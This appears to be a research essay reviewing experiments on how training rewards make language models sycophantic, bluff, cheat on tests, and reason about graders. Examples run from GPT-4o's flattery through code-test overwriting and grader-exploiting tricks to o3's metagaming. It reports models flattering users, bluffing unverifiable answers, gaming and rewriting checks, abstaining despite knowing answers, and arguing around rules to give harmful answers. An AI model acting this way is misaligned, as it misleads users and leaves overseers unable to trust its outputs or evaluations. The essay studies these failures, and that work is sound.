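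The new version of GPT‑4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

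This is good evidence that one ordinary round of training can make a model noticeably more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence that training acts on a small bias, because OpenAI did not publish how much extra reward flattery earned or how heavily it weighted the user ratings. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

Even so, a modest change in weights can turn a penalty for flattery into a reward. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the primary signal by 0.02 and raises its user rating by 0.10. If user ratings have 10% of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.008. If the weight on user ratings rises to 20%, flattery raises the total reward by 0.004.

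How quickly a gain of 0.004 makes flattery more common depends on how common it already is. On the earlier benchmark for a plain policy gradient, a strategy with this advantage would need about 5,000 updates to rise from 1% to 50%, but only about 170 to rise from 30% to 50%. Chatbots already flatter people often, so flattery could spread in a training run far too short for a rare strategy with the same advantage to spread.

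### Ranges for f and g

The results are easier to compare on a scale from 0 to 1. For ratings, this means dividing each difference by the distance between the lowest and highest possible ratings, which is six points on a seven-point scale and four on a five-point scale.

| Comparison | Original result | Gain on a 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| More agreement with the user, other features equal (Sharma and colleagues) | Wins up to about 56% | Up to 0.06 |
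| Sycophantic or not, live conversations (Cheng and colleagues) | 0.46 of 6 points | 0.08 |
| Sycophantic or not, imagined disputes (Cheng and colleagues) | 0.64 of 6 points | 0.11 |
| Default or accuracy-first (Naveed and Fain) | 0.64 of 4 points | 0.16 |
| Strongly sycophantic or default (Naveed and Fain) | −0.12 of 4 points | −0.03, not significant |
| Wrong programs, after or before training (Wen and colleagues) | 18.3 percentage points | 0.18 |
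| Wrong reading answers, after or before training (Wen and colleagues) | 23.5 to 24.1 percentage points | 0.24 |

These figures already account for detection, because the average rating includes scores from people who noticed the flattery or the error and marked it down. They therefore correspond to the whole bracket in the formula for D, (1 − d) × g − d × L. A net gain of 0.06 to 0.24 is a reasonable working range for tasks on which raters tend to err. With the earlier values of 10% for d and 0.5 for L, g is then between about 0.12 and 0.32. The top of the range is the least certain, because it comes from Wen and colleagues' comparison between two wrong answers.

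These data are much less informative about f. Most of the studies deliberately used material that raters were likely to misjudge, such as misconceptions, disputes where GPT-4o sided with the person at fault, or passages too long to read in three minutes. Treating their results as typical of training would overstate f. Sharma and colleagues' 15,000 pairs were a random sample of real preference data, but their regression estimates an average effect, not how many prompts a misleading answer would have won.

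A rough estimate of f therefore requires an assumption about how many training prompts include a user's mistaken belief. If 2% to 10% do, and raters favour agreement on 30% to 40% of those, as Shapira and colleagues' reward models did, this kind of conflict alone puts f between 0.6% and 4%. Multiplying by the net gain of 0.06 to 0.24 gives an average of about 0.0004 to 0.01 across all of training. Subtracting 0.002 for reasoning about graders puts D between roughly −0.002 and 0.008.

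Prompts without a mistaken belief could raise f considerably. Requests for advice about personal conflicts, or for long pieces of work that raters cannot check, may be common in training, and a model can be slightly too agreeable in almost any conversation. For most of these cases, nobody has published how often a misleading answer would beat the best honest one, which is much harder than beating a blunt correction.

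### Habits that need no knowledge of raters

A model could earn every gain in the table without knowing that anyone was rating it. In the experiments on misconceptions, personal conflicts and policy questions, researchers told the models how to behave and then measured how people reacted, so those experiments don't test the models' motives.

Wen and colleagues' experiment is more informative, because the misleading behaviour in it came from training. Training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and the student raters also tended to write simple tests. After training, faulty programs could pass three to five tests that the students wrote themselves, although the model had never seen those tests. Some of this behaviour looks as if the model had studied its raters, but a habit of getting simple cases right would produce the same result.

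Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity to spot faulty code. The detector was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. This would be expected if their model did not represent its errors as deception, but it is weak evidence because such a detector can fail for many other reasons.

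Sycophancy can also begin before reinforcement learning. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so. This training includes imitating example answers, so the sycophancy need not have come from reward. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began. Some kinds then increased, including praise for work the user says they like.

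The GPT-4o episode doesn't settle the question either. The flattery was so obvious that OpenAI withdrew the model within days, which is a poor result for a model whose goal is to stay in use. A model that aimed only for a high rating on its current answer would have had no reason to limit its flattery, and neither would a model with a simple habit of pleasing people.

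## Experiments that set the payoff for bluffing

Researchers can set the reward for a misleading answer when a program does the grading, whereas with human raters they have to estimate it. Bottman and Oblomkov did this with small language models. They gave a fixed reward for an answer that the grader could not check, varied the reward for an honest answer that it could check, and observed which one the models learned to give. In their most informative runs, the average rewards for the two answers differed by only a few hundredths.

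### Three tasks with a sure payoff

The main task uses logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple language of facts and if-then rules. The model has to say whether a goal follows from the facts. It can support a yes with a proof and a no with a complete list of everything that does follow, and a program checks either one. A valid proof earns a reward of 1. When the goal doesn't follow, a correct list earns r and a faulty one earns nothing. A yes without a valid proof always earns a reward, b, of 0.6, even when the goal doesn't follow and the yes is a bluff.

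In the second task, the model judges short Python functions, half of which contain a bug. If it calls a function buggy, it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it earns r only if the grader confirms the failure. Calling a function correct always earns 0.3, even when the function has a bug and the answer is therefore a bluff. This reward is fixed to reflect that tests can reveal a bug but cannot rule one out.

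The third task uses school arithmetic problems. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ. Adding λ to every reward leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so this is equivalent to giving 1 + λ for a correct answer, λ for abstaining, and 0 for a wrong answer. Here abstaining earns the guaranteed reward, and the failure to watch for is a model that says "I don't know" when it does know the answer.

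The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. Training used GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation, with eight answers to each of 64 prompts per step. Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty as the share of unprovable goals or buggy programs on which the model gave the honest verdict. In arithmetic, they measured it as the share of problems the model answered. They counted a run as surviving if honesty at the last evaluation was at least 60%, and as collapsed if it was 20% or less.

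### When a bluff earns more than trying

A bluff always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, the model's success rate, so it earns p × r on average. Suppose that k of the eight answers in a group are bluffs. The group's expected average reward is [k × b + (8 − k) × p × r]/8, and subtracting this from b gives the bluff's expected advantage within the group:

(8 − k)/8 × (b − p × r).

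Whatever the value of k, in a group that contains both kinds of answer, GRPO on average makes bluffing more common if p × r is below b and honest attempts more common if it is above. The simple rule therefore predicts that honest attempts survive when p × r/b is greater than 1.

### How correct answers can spread a bluff

The simple rule leaves out the items where the unchecked answer is right. Training a model to call correct programs "correct" also makes it more likely to call buggy ones "correct".

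To include this effect, let h be the probability that the model calls a program buggy. GRPO moves the log-odds of that verdict in proportion to h × (1 − h) times the reward gap between the two verdicts. On a buggy program, the gap is p × r − b. On a correct program, it is −m, where m is the reward the model loses by wrongly calling the program buggy. Let W be the sum of h × (1 − h) over the buggy programs and V the same sum over the correct ones. The total push towards honesty on buggy programs is then proportional to

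W × (p̃ × r − b) − s × V × m,

which is positive exactly when

p̃ × r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = (s × V × m)/(W × b).

| Term | Meaning | Value for the 3-billion-parameter coding model before training |
|---|---|---|
| p̃ | Success rate, giving most weight to programs on which the model still wavers | 0.67, against a plain rate of 0.735 |
| s | How far an update on a correct program moves verdicts on buggy ones, compared with an update on a buggy program | 0.89 |
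| V/W | How much the model wavers on correct programs, compared with buggy ones | 1.04 |
| m/b | Reward lost by a false accusation, as a multiple of the bluff's payoff | 1 |
| κ | Total pull from the correct programs | 0.92 |

On the easier logic task, κ starts at about 2.7, so the full condition is initially much stricter than the simple rule. The pull fades as the model settles on the right verdict for the other items, because h × (1 − h) approaches zero, and the simple rule then applies again. The derivation assumes small updates and averages the influence of one item on another, so it gives the direction of a single step, not the end point of a run.

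### Runs close to the threshold

In all seven conditions that Bottman and Oblomkov tested, no run with a ratio above 1 had collapsed by the end. For runs with a working checker, the table gives the ratios closest to the threshold where either all runs collapsed or all survived. "Pre-trained with checks" means that the model had already been trained with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists.

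| Condition | Starting success rate | All collapsed at | All survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Easier logic puzzles, pre-trained with checks | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Harder logic puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Harder logic puzzles, pre-trained with checks | 0.77 | No collapse | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
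| Arithmetic with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Most of these limits are based on one run, and the gaps for code are wide. In the arithmetic runs that collapsed, the model abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

The easier logic puzzles, where the ratio of honest to bluffing reward was 0.95, are the best test of a small reward advantage. At the start, an honest attempt earned about 0.57 on average and a bluff earned 0.60. This advantage of 0.03 is half the low end of the working range for human raters, which is 0.06 to 0.24.

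Bottman and Oblomkov ran this test with two kinds of reward. The first rewarded a "no" only when the checker accepted the model's list. The second gave r at random, regardless of the list, as often as the starting model would have earned it from the checker. An honest attempt initially earned the same average reward under both, but as the model improved, that average rose only with the checker.

The model was about 99% honest before training, but by step 80 all four lottery runs were at most 2% honest. Bluffing therefore took over in fewer than 100 updates with an advantage of 0.03, even though it started out rare. However, the puzzles whose correct answer was yes helped bluffing spread, and the number of updates depends on the learning rate, so we can't assume that other small advantages would take over as fast.

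Honesty also fell in the four checked runs, to between 6% and 48%, but it recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. Practice raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio from 0.95 to about 1.07. Most of the improvement was real skill, since only about one point of the 12-point rise in the share of valid attempts came from the model attempting easier puzzles.

Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the model has to improve before bluffs crowd out the honest attempts it learns from. In one of the four runs, honesty was 6% at step 80 and 81% at step 120. A developer who stopped that run at step 80 would have had a model that almost always bluffed, even though 40 more steps made it mostly honest.

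Chance also affected the results. At a ratio of 0.93, two checked runs looked alike for 30 steps, but after 100 steps one was 76% honest and the other 35%. At 0.80, where the bluff's advantage was 0.12, every run collapsed. Before the runs on the harder puzzles at 0.92 had finished, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction from a simulation that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of surviving. None of the three survived, and they ended between 20% and 47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less in the lottery runs.

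### Early dips and overpaid honesty

Training can also move a model towards bluffing even when honesty earns more. On the easier logic puzzles at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% before it recovered, because κ was still large. The dip was much deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, an honest attempt earned 25% more on average at the start of training, yet the Qwen coding model's honesty fell from 66% to zero by step 30, when it bluffed on every buggy program in the test. By step 100, honesty had recovered only to 39%.

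To test the explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the same model on buggy programs alone, which makes κ zero. The dip disappeared, and honesty reached 92% by step 10. But with no correct programs to learn from, the model called every correct program buggy by step 30.

Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily caused similar harm. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs that the Qwen model called correct fell from 80% to 13% by step 30 and recovered only to 45% by step 100. Phi-3.5-mini ended at 52%, down from 74%. At a ratio of 2, neither model ended up worse on correct programs. The predicted threshold for harm, based on the measured influence between the two kinds of program, was a ratio of about 2.2. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a similar result from another team, whose training against sycophancy raised the share of true statements that a model called false from 38.5% to 51.5%.

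### Paying generously first

If practice raises a model's success rate, a payoff for bluffing that would have ruined the original model may be safe for the trained one. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on the harder logic puzzles. They first trained the model for 200 steps with no reward for unproved claims, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then introduced the payoff for bluffing and set r at 1.39 times b, which gave a ratio of 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the trained one.

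In three runs of 160 steps, the improved model stayed at least 67% honest and ended between 78% and 82%. The original model, trained at the same payoff from the start, fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended between 20% and 47%. The improved model had 200 more steps of training, so the difference could come from the order of the payoffs, the extra training, or both.

A test on the easier puzzles comes closer to isolating the effect of practice. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95. With a checker in the first phase, the model stayed between 89% and 99% honest after the cut. With a lottery instead, its success rate did not improve, and honesty dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%. Each result comes from a single run. The payoffs and the number of steps were the same, so the lack of practice probably caused the dip.

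These results show that starting skill and the order of training can also decide the outcome when two strategies earn nearly the same reward. The estimates of slack in a short run were based on a fixed reward advantage, but here the advantage changed sign during training because the honest strategy was harder and had more room to improve.

### Whether the models were gaming their training

Nothing in the experiments indicates that the models reasoned about being in training. On the logic and code tasks, they gave their verdict at the start of the answer, before any written reasoning. A habit of saying yes, strengthened by reward, would explain the results.

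The models' internal activity still distinguished provable goals from unprovable ones after training. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to this activity before training. In the collapsed models for the easier puzzles, the classifier still scored a provable goal higher than an unprovable one 92–99% of the time. This supports calling the behavior a "bluff", but it doesn't show that the models represented why the answer earned reward.

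Unlike human raters, the grader was also a program that applied fixed rules and never caught a bluff. The largest model had under 4 billion parameters, so the experiments cannot show whether a model that understood its grader would find the higher-reward answer sooner.

### Changing the odds of being caught

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied which answers a second, reliable grader checked. In one of their two settings, a 4-billion-parameter model solved programming problems but could also pass without solving them by writing its own test function. A pass earned a reward of 3.5, ordinary failing code earned 0.5, and a cheat that the second grader caught earned −2.5. Training began from a checkpoint at which about a quarter of the answers were cheats.

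Checking a random third of the passing answers did not stop the cheating, which stood at 46–56% late in training. A cheat still earned an average reward of 0.67 × 3.5 − 0.33 × 2.5 = 1.52, three times as much as an honest failure. Removing the incentive would have required catching at least 50% of cheats. Checking whole groups of answers chosen at random left cheating at 36–52%.

Li and colleagues then used the same proportional budget on prompts where the fewest answers passed. GRPO rewards a cheat most on these prompts because the cheat's reward is far above the low group average. Cheating fell to near zero within about ten steps. In 33 of 39 runs across both settings, the direction of the initial push on cheating correctly predicted whether training would suppress it. The size of the push was less informative. A rule that improved it in theory did worse in training.

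Egashira and colleagues varied how often a trick earned reward by switching between a flawed grader and a perfect one. When the flawed grader passed any sum containing the word "python", using the perfect grader at every tenth step only slightly delayed the collapse in accuracy. Using it at every second step prevented the collapse.

### When honest success is rare

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) kept the reward for cheating the same and made reward for honest solutions scarcer. They trained two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems and let them overwrite the tests. In the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own code failed the new versions. They went back to solving problems honestly for about 15 steps, earned little reward, and then returned to cheating, this time with tests that always passed.

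On easier problems, one of the two models kept solving honestly instead of returning to cheating. Wu and Tang also capped the number of correct solutions that could influence each update, at levels from 50 down to 10. Both models returned to cheating sooner when the cap was lower.

This bears on Vendrov's argument that punishing clumsy deception could keep training from producing skilled deception. At first, failed attempts drove the models away from cheating, but only briefly. But the failures carried no extra penalty, and adding one might have kept the models away for longer.

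A safe option can take over in the same way when real success is rare. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to cross a maze. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, hitting a wall or running out of time earned nothing, and an easily reached safe square earned a fixed amount. When the safe square earned 0.1, the network almost never used it. At 0.2, the network still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving. At 0.3 and above, it stopped going to the goal entirely.

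The collapse lasts because a plain policy gradient is slow to bring back a strategy that has become rare. Arora and colleagues avoided this by replacing the average reward with an objective based on the log probabilities of succeeding and of avoiding error. On competition mathematics, a language model trained this way learned to abstain, which cut its error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% while lowering its success rate by only 3.1 points. So changing how training uses the rewards can matter as much as changing their sizes.

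### How often the model stumbles on the exploit

Other experiments varied how often a model tries an exploit. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) used number puzzles in which models could edit the problem or the test. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two models that had not cheated before, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then cheated on over 96% of test problems. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated.

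The researchers also varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total at 2,000. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the share changed only how soon cheating spread, and cheating reached about 80% in every case. In two other models, the share also affected the final level of cheating, which was about 19% and 40% with 5% cheating examples, compared with 45–52% with 10% or 20%.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured the timing more closely. Their grader was a language model that sometimes accepted meaningless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce 14 such tricks at different rates and then trained it for up to 300 steps. For each trick, they multiplied how often the model used it by how often the grader accepted it. In all 12 main runs where a trick took hold, the trick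 with the highest product took hold first. The trick that the grader accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

The time a trick took to become common was roughly inversely proportional to this product. A plain policy gradient would produce the same pattern for rare strategies. Under the simpler rule that log-odds rise steadily, starting at 0.1% instead of 1% would lengthen training by only about half. The results therefore favour the slower policy-gradient rule, at least for tricks that start at a few percent or less.

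Before fine-tuning, the model used these tricks in 19 of 174,760 answers. Even a grader that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 uses per step on average. Each trick that took hold had first been rewarded at least 234 times, which would take more than 7,800 steps at that rate, although reinforcement would speed this up. In the runs without fine-tuning on tricks, none took hold within 300 steps.

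Given more time, a rarer trick that earned more reward could overtake the first. Lyu and colleagues tested this in four runs with two tricks each, where the grader accepted the more common trick less often. The common trick spread first in every run. In three runs, the rarer trick had replaced it by step 300. In the fourth, the rarer trick disappeared from the model's answers before it could spread.

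## Experiments that reward models for breaking rules they were trained to follow

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model trained to have an honest character would resist rewards for dishonesty. They used character training to teach gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters, a constitution, or written set of rules for its conduct. They then rewarded it for breaking rules in two settings. Character training slowed the rule-breaking in one setting but did not prevent it in either.

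### Teaching the rules

The constitution had five rules for the model: avoid helping with serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model had neither the America preference nor the cheese preference, so these two were used to measure how well it had learned the constitution. One version of the constitution gave no reasons for the rules. In another, the stated reason was that the constitution assigned them, and in a third, the other four rules were derived from loyalty to America.

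Training had three stages. The model first learned from roughly 13,000 to 14,000 synthetic documents describing an assistant that followed the rules. Next, the original model answered about 2,000 questions with the constitution in its context. Judges discarded answers that broke a rule or relied on another policy, and the model learned to give the remaining answers without the constitution in its context. The last stage was 60 steps of GRPO, in which another language model gave a reward of 1 to helpful answers that broke no rule and 0 to the rest.

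The trained models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. They also cheated less on School of Reward Hacks, a set of short tasks whose prompts reveal a flawed scoring method, such as counting words like "grateful" in a thank-you note. But on one coding benchmark they cheated about as often as the original model, even before anyone rewarded them for cheating.

### Rewarding harmful answers

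In the first test, Khursheed and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as maths problems, then rewarded the model for answering the rewritten versions and penalised it for answering the originals. A judge scored how fully each answer delivered what the user wanted. Its rubric gives about 0.1 for a flat refusal to a rewritten request and 1 for a complete answer. The rewritten requests made up a quarter of the prompts, so breaking the rule raised average reward by up to 0.225, 50 times the 0.0045 advantage in the worked example.

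In some runs, the judge from the third stage of character training scored answers to the other prompts against the constitution, while models still earned reward for fully answering the rewritten harmful requests. The table gives the share of 313 new rewritten requests that the models answered in a seriously harmful way.

| Model | Reward on the other prompts | Before | 60 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
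| Original | Helpfulness | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | Helpfulness | At most 1.4% | 51–71%, average 60% | 85–91% |
| Original | Constitution | 8% | 67% | Not run |
| Character-trained | Constitution | At most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73%, average 65% |

With the helpfulness reward, the character-trained models were well behind the original at 60 steps but had almost caught up by 120. The constitution reward slowed them much more, but it also slowed the original model, so some of that effect came from the reward itself. Training on the other prompts probably affected how the models responded to the harmful ones, much as correct programs affected verdicts on buggy programs in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments.

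Khursheed and colleagues removed the rule against harm from the constitution and repeated the whole process. The new model reached 59% after 60 steps, compared with 55–64% for models that had learned the rule, so the rule did not cause the delay. Something else in the character training, perhaps the habit of checking rules before answering, must have slowed the change.

### How much of the delay came from a lower starting rate

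The character-trained models started with fewer harmful answers, which would delay them even if they learned just as fast. The earlier training-time formulas give a rough estimate of this delay.

The original model's log-odds of answering harmfully rose from about −2.4 to 1.5 in 60 steps, or 0.066 per step. At that rate, a model that starts out answering harmfully 1.4% of the time would need about 71 steps to reach 60%. Under a plain policy gradient with the same calibration, it would need about 206 steps. The character-trained models averaged 60% after only 60 steps, so their lower starting rate is enough to explain the delay. There is no sign that their character slowed the change further once training began.

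The comparison is approximate, since the table counts requests and the formulas use the chance of a harmful answer on each attempt. The judge also gave some credit for partial answers, so training could build on them. This may be why the change came so much faster than the plain policy gradient predicts.

Training raised the rate of harmful answers even when it started too low to measure. In a separate run, Khursheed and colleagues trained the original model to answer harmful requests only when the user claimed to be one of its graders. The model gave no harmful answers in the test before this training. After 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of requests that included the claim and under 1% of those that didn't.

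The character-trained models' rate of harmful answers also rose without any reward for harm. It reached about the original model's 8% when the researchers replaced the rewritten harmful requests in training with harmless ones. Ordinary training could therefore raise the low rate that character training produces, so models would take less time to learn rule-breaking if it were later rewarded.

### Rewarding cheating on code

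The second experiment used programming tasks that models could pass by cheating, for example by editing the tests. Training lasted 50 steps, each with 40 tasks and eight attempts per task. Khursheed and colleagues then measured cheating on new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that no correct program could pass. In the prompt, they told the model to stop and report such contradictions.

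On one set of these problems, the original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat. The version whose constitution simply assigned the rules reached 52%, and the version based on loyalty to America reached 13%. Repeat runs of the same model also varied a great deal, and Khursheed and colleagues do not attribute the gap between the two versions to their constitutions.

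For comparison, the researchers trained both versions on ordinary bug-fixing tasks with protected tests. Afterward, the first version cheated on 0.5% of the problems and the second on 6.4%. Coding practice alone therefore cannot explain the first version's rise to 52%. The evidence is weaker for the second version, especially since the researchers did each comparison run only once.

Adding questions about the constitution to roughly a quarter of the training did not reduce cheating on these problems. Models given ordinary chat requests in place of those questions cheated no more, and sometimes less. Some of the constitution questions were about not gaming a metric, but they were single exchanges, whereas the coding tasks let the model use tools over many turns. The researchers compared hack rates only before and after training, so the results do not show whether character delayed the cheating.

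### What survived on other tasks

Character held up better on tasks unlike those that rewarded rule-breaking. After the coding runs, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original on School of Reward Hacks. Constitution questions did help there. The two versions cheated on 26% and 24% of tasks when the mix included those questions, and both cheated on 37% when ordinary chat replaced them. These tasks are short and mostly in plain language, like the constitution questions.

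Training on harmful requests made the original model lie more on a test that pressures models to state falsehoods, but it barely changed the character-trained models. But all the models became more likely to take harmful actions, such as leaking confidential documents, in simulated office scenarios. The character-trained models did so 6 to 11 percentage points more often after this training than after the same training with harmless requests, so the reward for harmful answers probably caused the increase.

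The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived, while the preference for America often weakened. The preference for America fell from close to 100% to 60% and 77% even after the ordinary bug-fixing runs, which didn't reward breaking rules. A trait that fades during training may therefore have faded through drift, not because it earned less reward than its replacement.

Anthropic saw a similar split in a Claude model that it trained on hackable environments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this model did no worse than the regular one on alignment tasks that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading.

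### How the models explained their rules away

The character-trained models still usually referred to their rules when they broke them. By step 120 of the first test, 92% of their harmful answers followed written reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One argument was that the weapon in question was only a small one. The original model often gave no justification and treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

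The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not directly encourage these arguments. They may have spread because a model that had learned to consult its rules needed a way around them to give the rewarded answer. Reminding the models of their constitution lowered the rate of harmful answers in nearly every run, but most of the training's effect remained.

Arguing that a rule has an exception is different from working out what a grader wants. In the run where users claimed to be graders, though, the model's reasoning before 94% of its harmful answers gave the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply. The model also answered harmfully after a paraphrase of the claim, and less often after a denial, so it was responding at least partly to the claim's meaning.

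This is some evidence that training can teach a model to act on the wishes of a stated grader. But the prompt spelled out those wishes, and the requests that earned reward differed from those that earned a penalty only in the user's claim to be the grader. A model could learn to obey users who make that claim without becoming a general reward-seeker. Models rewarded for the same behaviour in the two setups gave quite different reasons for it.

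### Studies in which training lasted better

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, report that reinforcement learning made an OpenAI model more resistant to harmful training. In this reinforcement learning, 5% of the data rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three broad alignment tests fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not received the reinforcement learning.

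On two health tests, which measured the behaviour the fine-tuning targeted, scores fell by 0.26 and 0.33, a much smaller difference. This fits Khursheed and colleagues' finding that character gives little protection where later training directly opposes it. The harmful training also worked differently, since the model imitated bad answers instead of having to discover that they earned reward.

The comparison model did not receive the same amount of computation in this test, although Khursheed and colleagues say it did. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make behaviour harder to change, so the resistance may not come from the beneficial traits.

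An experiment by Colognese and Ward (2026) is closer to the coding test. Khursheed and colleagues report that the pair gave models characters that favoured cheating, opposed it or were neutral, then rewarded cheating. The pair concluded that character training can reduce reward hacking, although the anti-cheating models that did learn to cheat showed more motivated reasoning. Their models learned a single trait by imitating examples, while gpt-oss-20b learned five rules through documents, examples and rewards. The coding environments also differed, so it is unclear whether the better result came from the narrower character or the easier test.

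Other traits have lasted when later training did not reward their opposite. Khursheed and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during reinforcement learning for general capabilities. However, they also cite Korbak and colleagues (2026), who found that some effects of earlier alignment training washed out under capabilities training. Removing the opposing reward helps but evidently does not guarantee that character will last.

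A model can even become more honest during training that rewards cheating, provided that honesty doesn't reduce its reward. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) taught a model to admit when a hint in the prompt had influenced its answer, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following hints to wrong answers. Admissions rose from 42% before reinforcement learning to as much as 94% afterward, while a model that hadn't been taught to admit using hints reached only 10%. Admitting to a hint probably earned no less reward than hiding it, so training put no pressure on the model to stop.

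### What a delay is worth when training stops early

In the constitution-reward runs, models at step 60 answered harmfully less than half as often, on average, as they did at step 120. Character therefore made a large difference in a short run, but most of that difference would have disappeared in a longer one.

The reward for breaking the rules was large and deliberate, so the study doesn't show how character affects the outcome when the advantage is small. If training time were inversely proportional to average advantage, cutting the advantage from 0.225 to 0.0045 would increase 60 steps to 3,000. A 20-step delay would become 1,000 steps, which could easily be longer than the training run.

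This could fail for two reasons. First, standard GRPO's rescaling can cancel the size of the reward gap, so that only the rarity of conflict episodes slows training. Reducing those episodes from 25% to 5% of prompts would then stretch 60 steps to only 300. Second, a longer run gives unrelated training more time to erode the character. Measurements at several sizes of advantage would help settle this, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

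Models can also learn reward hacking much more slowly than other behavior when training isn't designed to reward it so heavily. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI trained models on tasks with a secure and an insecure grader and tracked the gap between the two rewards. The gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and no run within the group's budget produced a high rate of hacking. Some of the gap came from honest attempts whose buggy programs passed the insecure grader.

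Stopping training early is most useful if developers can tell when to stop. In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles, cheating began to rise sharply when true performance levelled off in two models and when it fell in two others, so a developer with a reliable second measure of performance could have stopped at about the right time. True performance was a less dependable warning in Khursheed and colleagues' coding runs, because on one of their two benchmarks, training that rewarded cheating also made the models better at solving the original problems, whose tests were sound.

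## Reasoning about graders and cheating in frontier training runs

As OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3, the model wrote more and more about how someone might be grading it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) described this change in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* on OpenAI's alignment blog. They studied a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to make o3 more capable. More recent OpenAI runs have shown a similar increase.

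### What changed during o3's training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested checkpoints from this stretch of training on alignment tests, which tempt a model to misbehave, and on hard engineering problems that OpenAI uses to measure ability. In one alignment test, the model works at a treatment plant and has to record a reading above the permitted limit. The share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on those tests, but it never did so on the engineering problems. Metagaming, which also includes reasoning about hidden tests, monitors and reward, increased on both.

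In the treatment-plant test, metagaming became steadily more common while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. Incentives mattered more. In a quiz, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Later checkpoints reasoned much more about being evaluated than earlier ones did. There was no such increase when the researchers said instead that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

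The model's actions changed too. It began to search its working environment for a grader that it assumed was there.

In replies to readers, the researchers said the model reasoned in much the same way when fixing ordinary bugs, considering what hidden tests would check and how the grader was probably built. They saw almost none of this reasoning on very simple coding problems, in single-turn questions about research ideas, or in about 100 tasks where a user explicitly permitted something that looked risky. The one exception among those tasks was a request for a convincing phishing email. One researcher's informal rule of thumb was to expect such reasoning wherever it would have helped a model that had only seen capability tasks rewarded by outcome.

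### More metagaming without more hacking

If o3 had been using this reasoning to cheat for extra reward, successful reward hacks should have become more common. Schoen and Nitishinskaya observed very few across all the training environments throughout the stretch. They give no rate, but a rate would put an upper limit on how much reward hacking earned. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a hack can add at most 1 to an episode's reward, so hacks in 0.1% of episodes would add at most 0.001 to the average.

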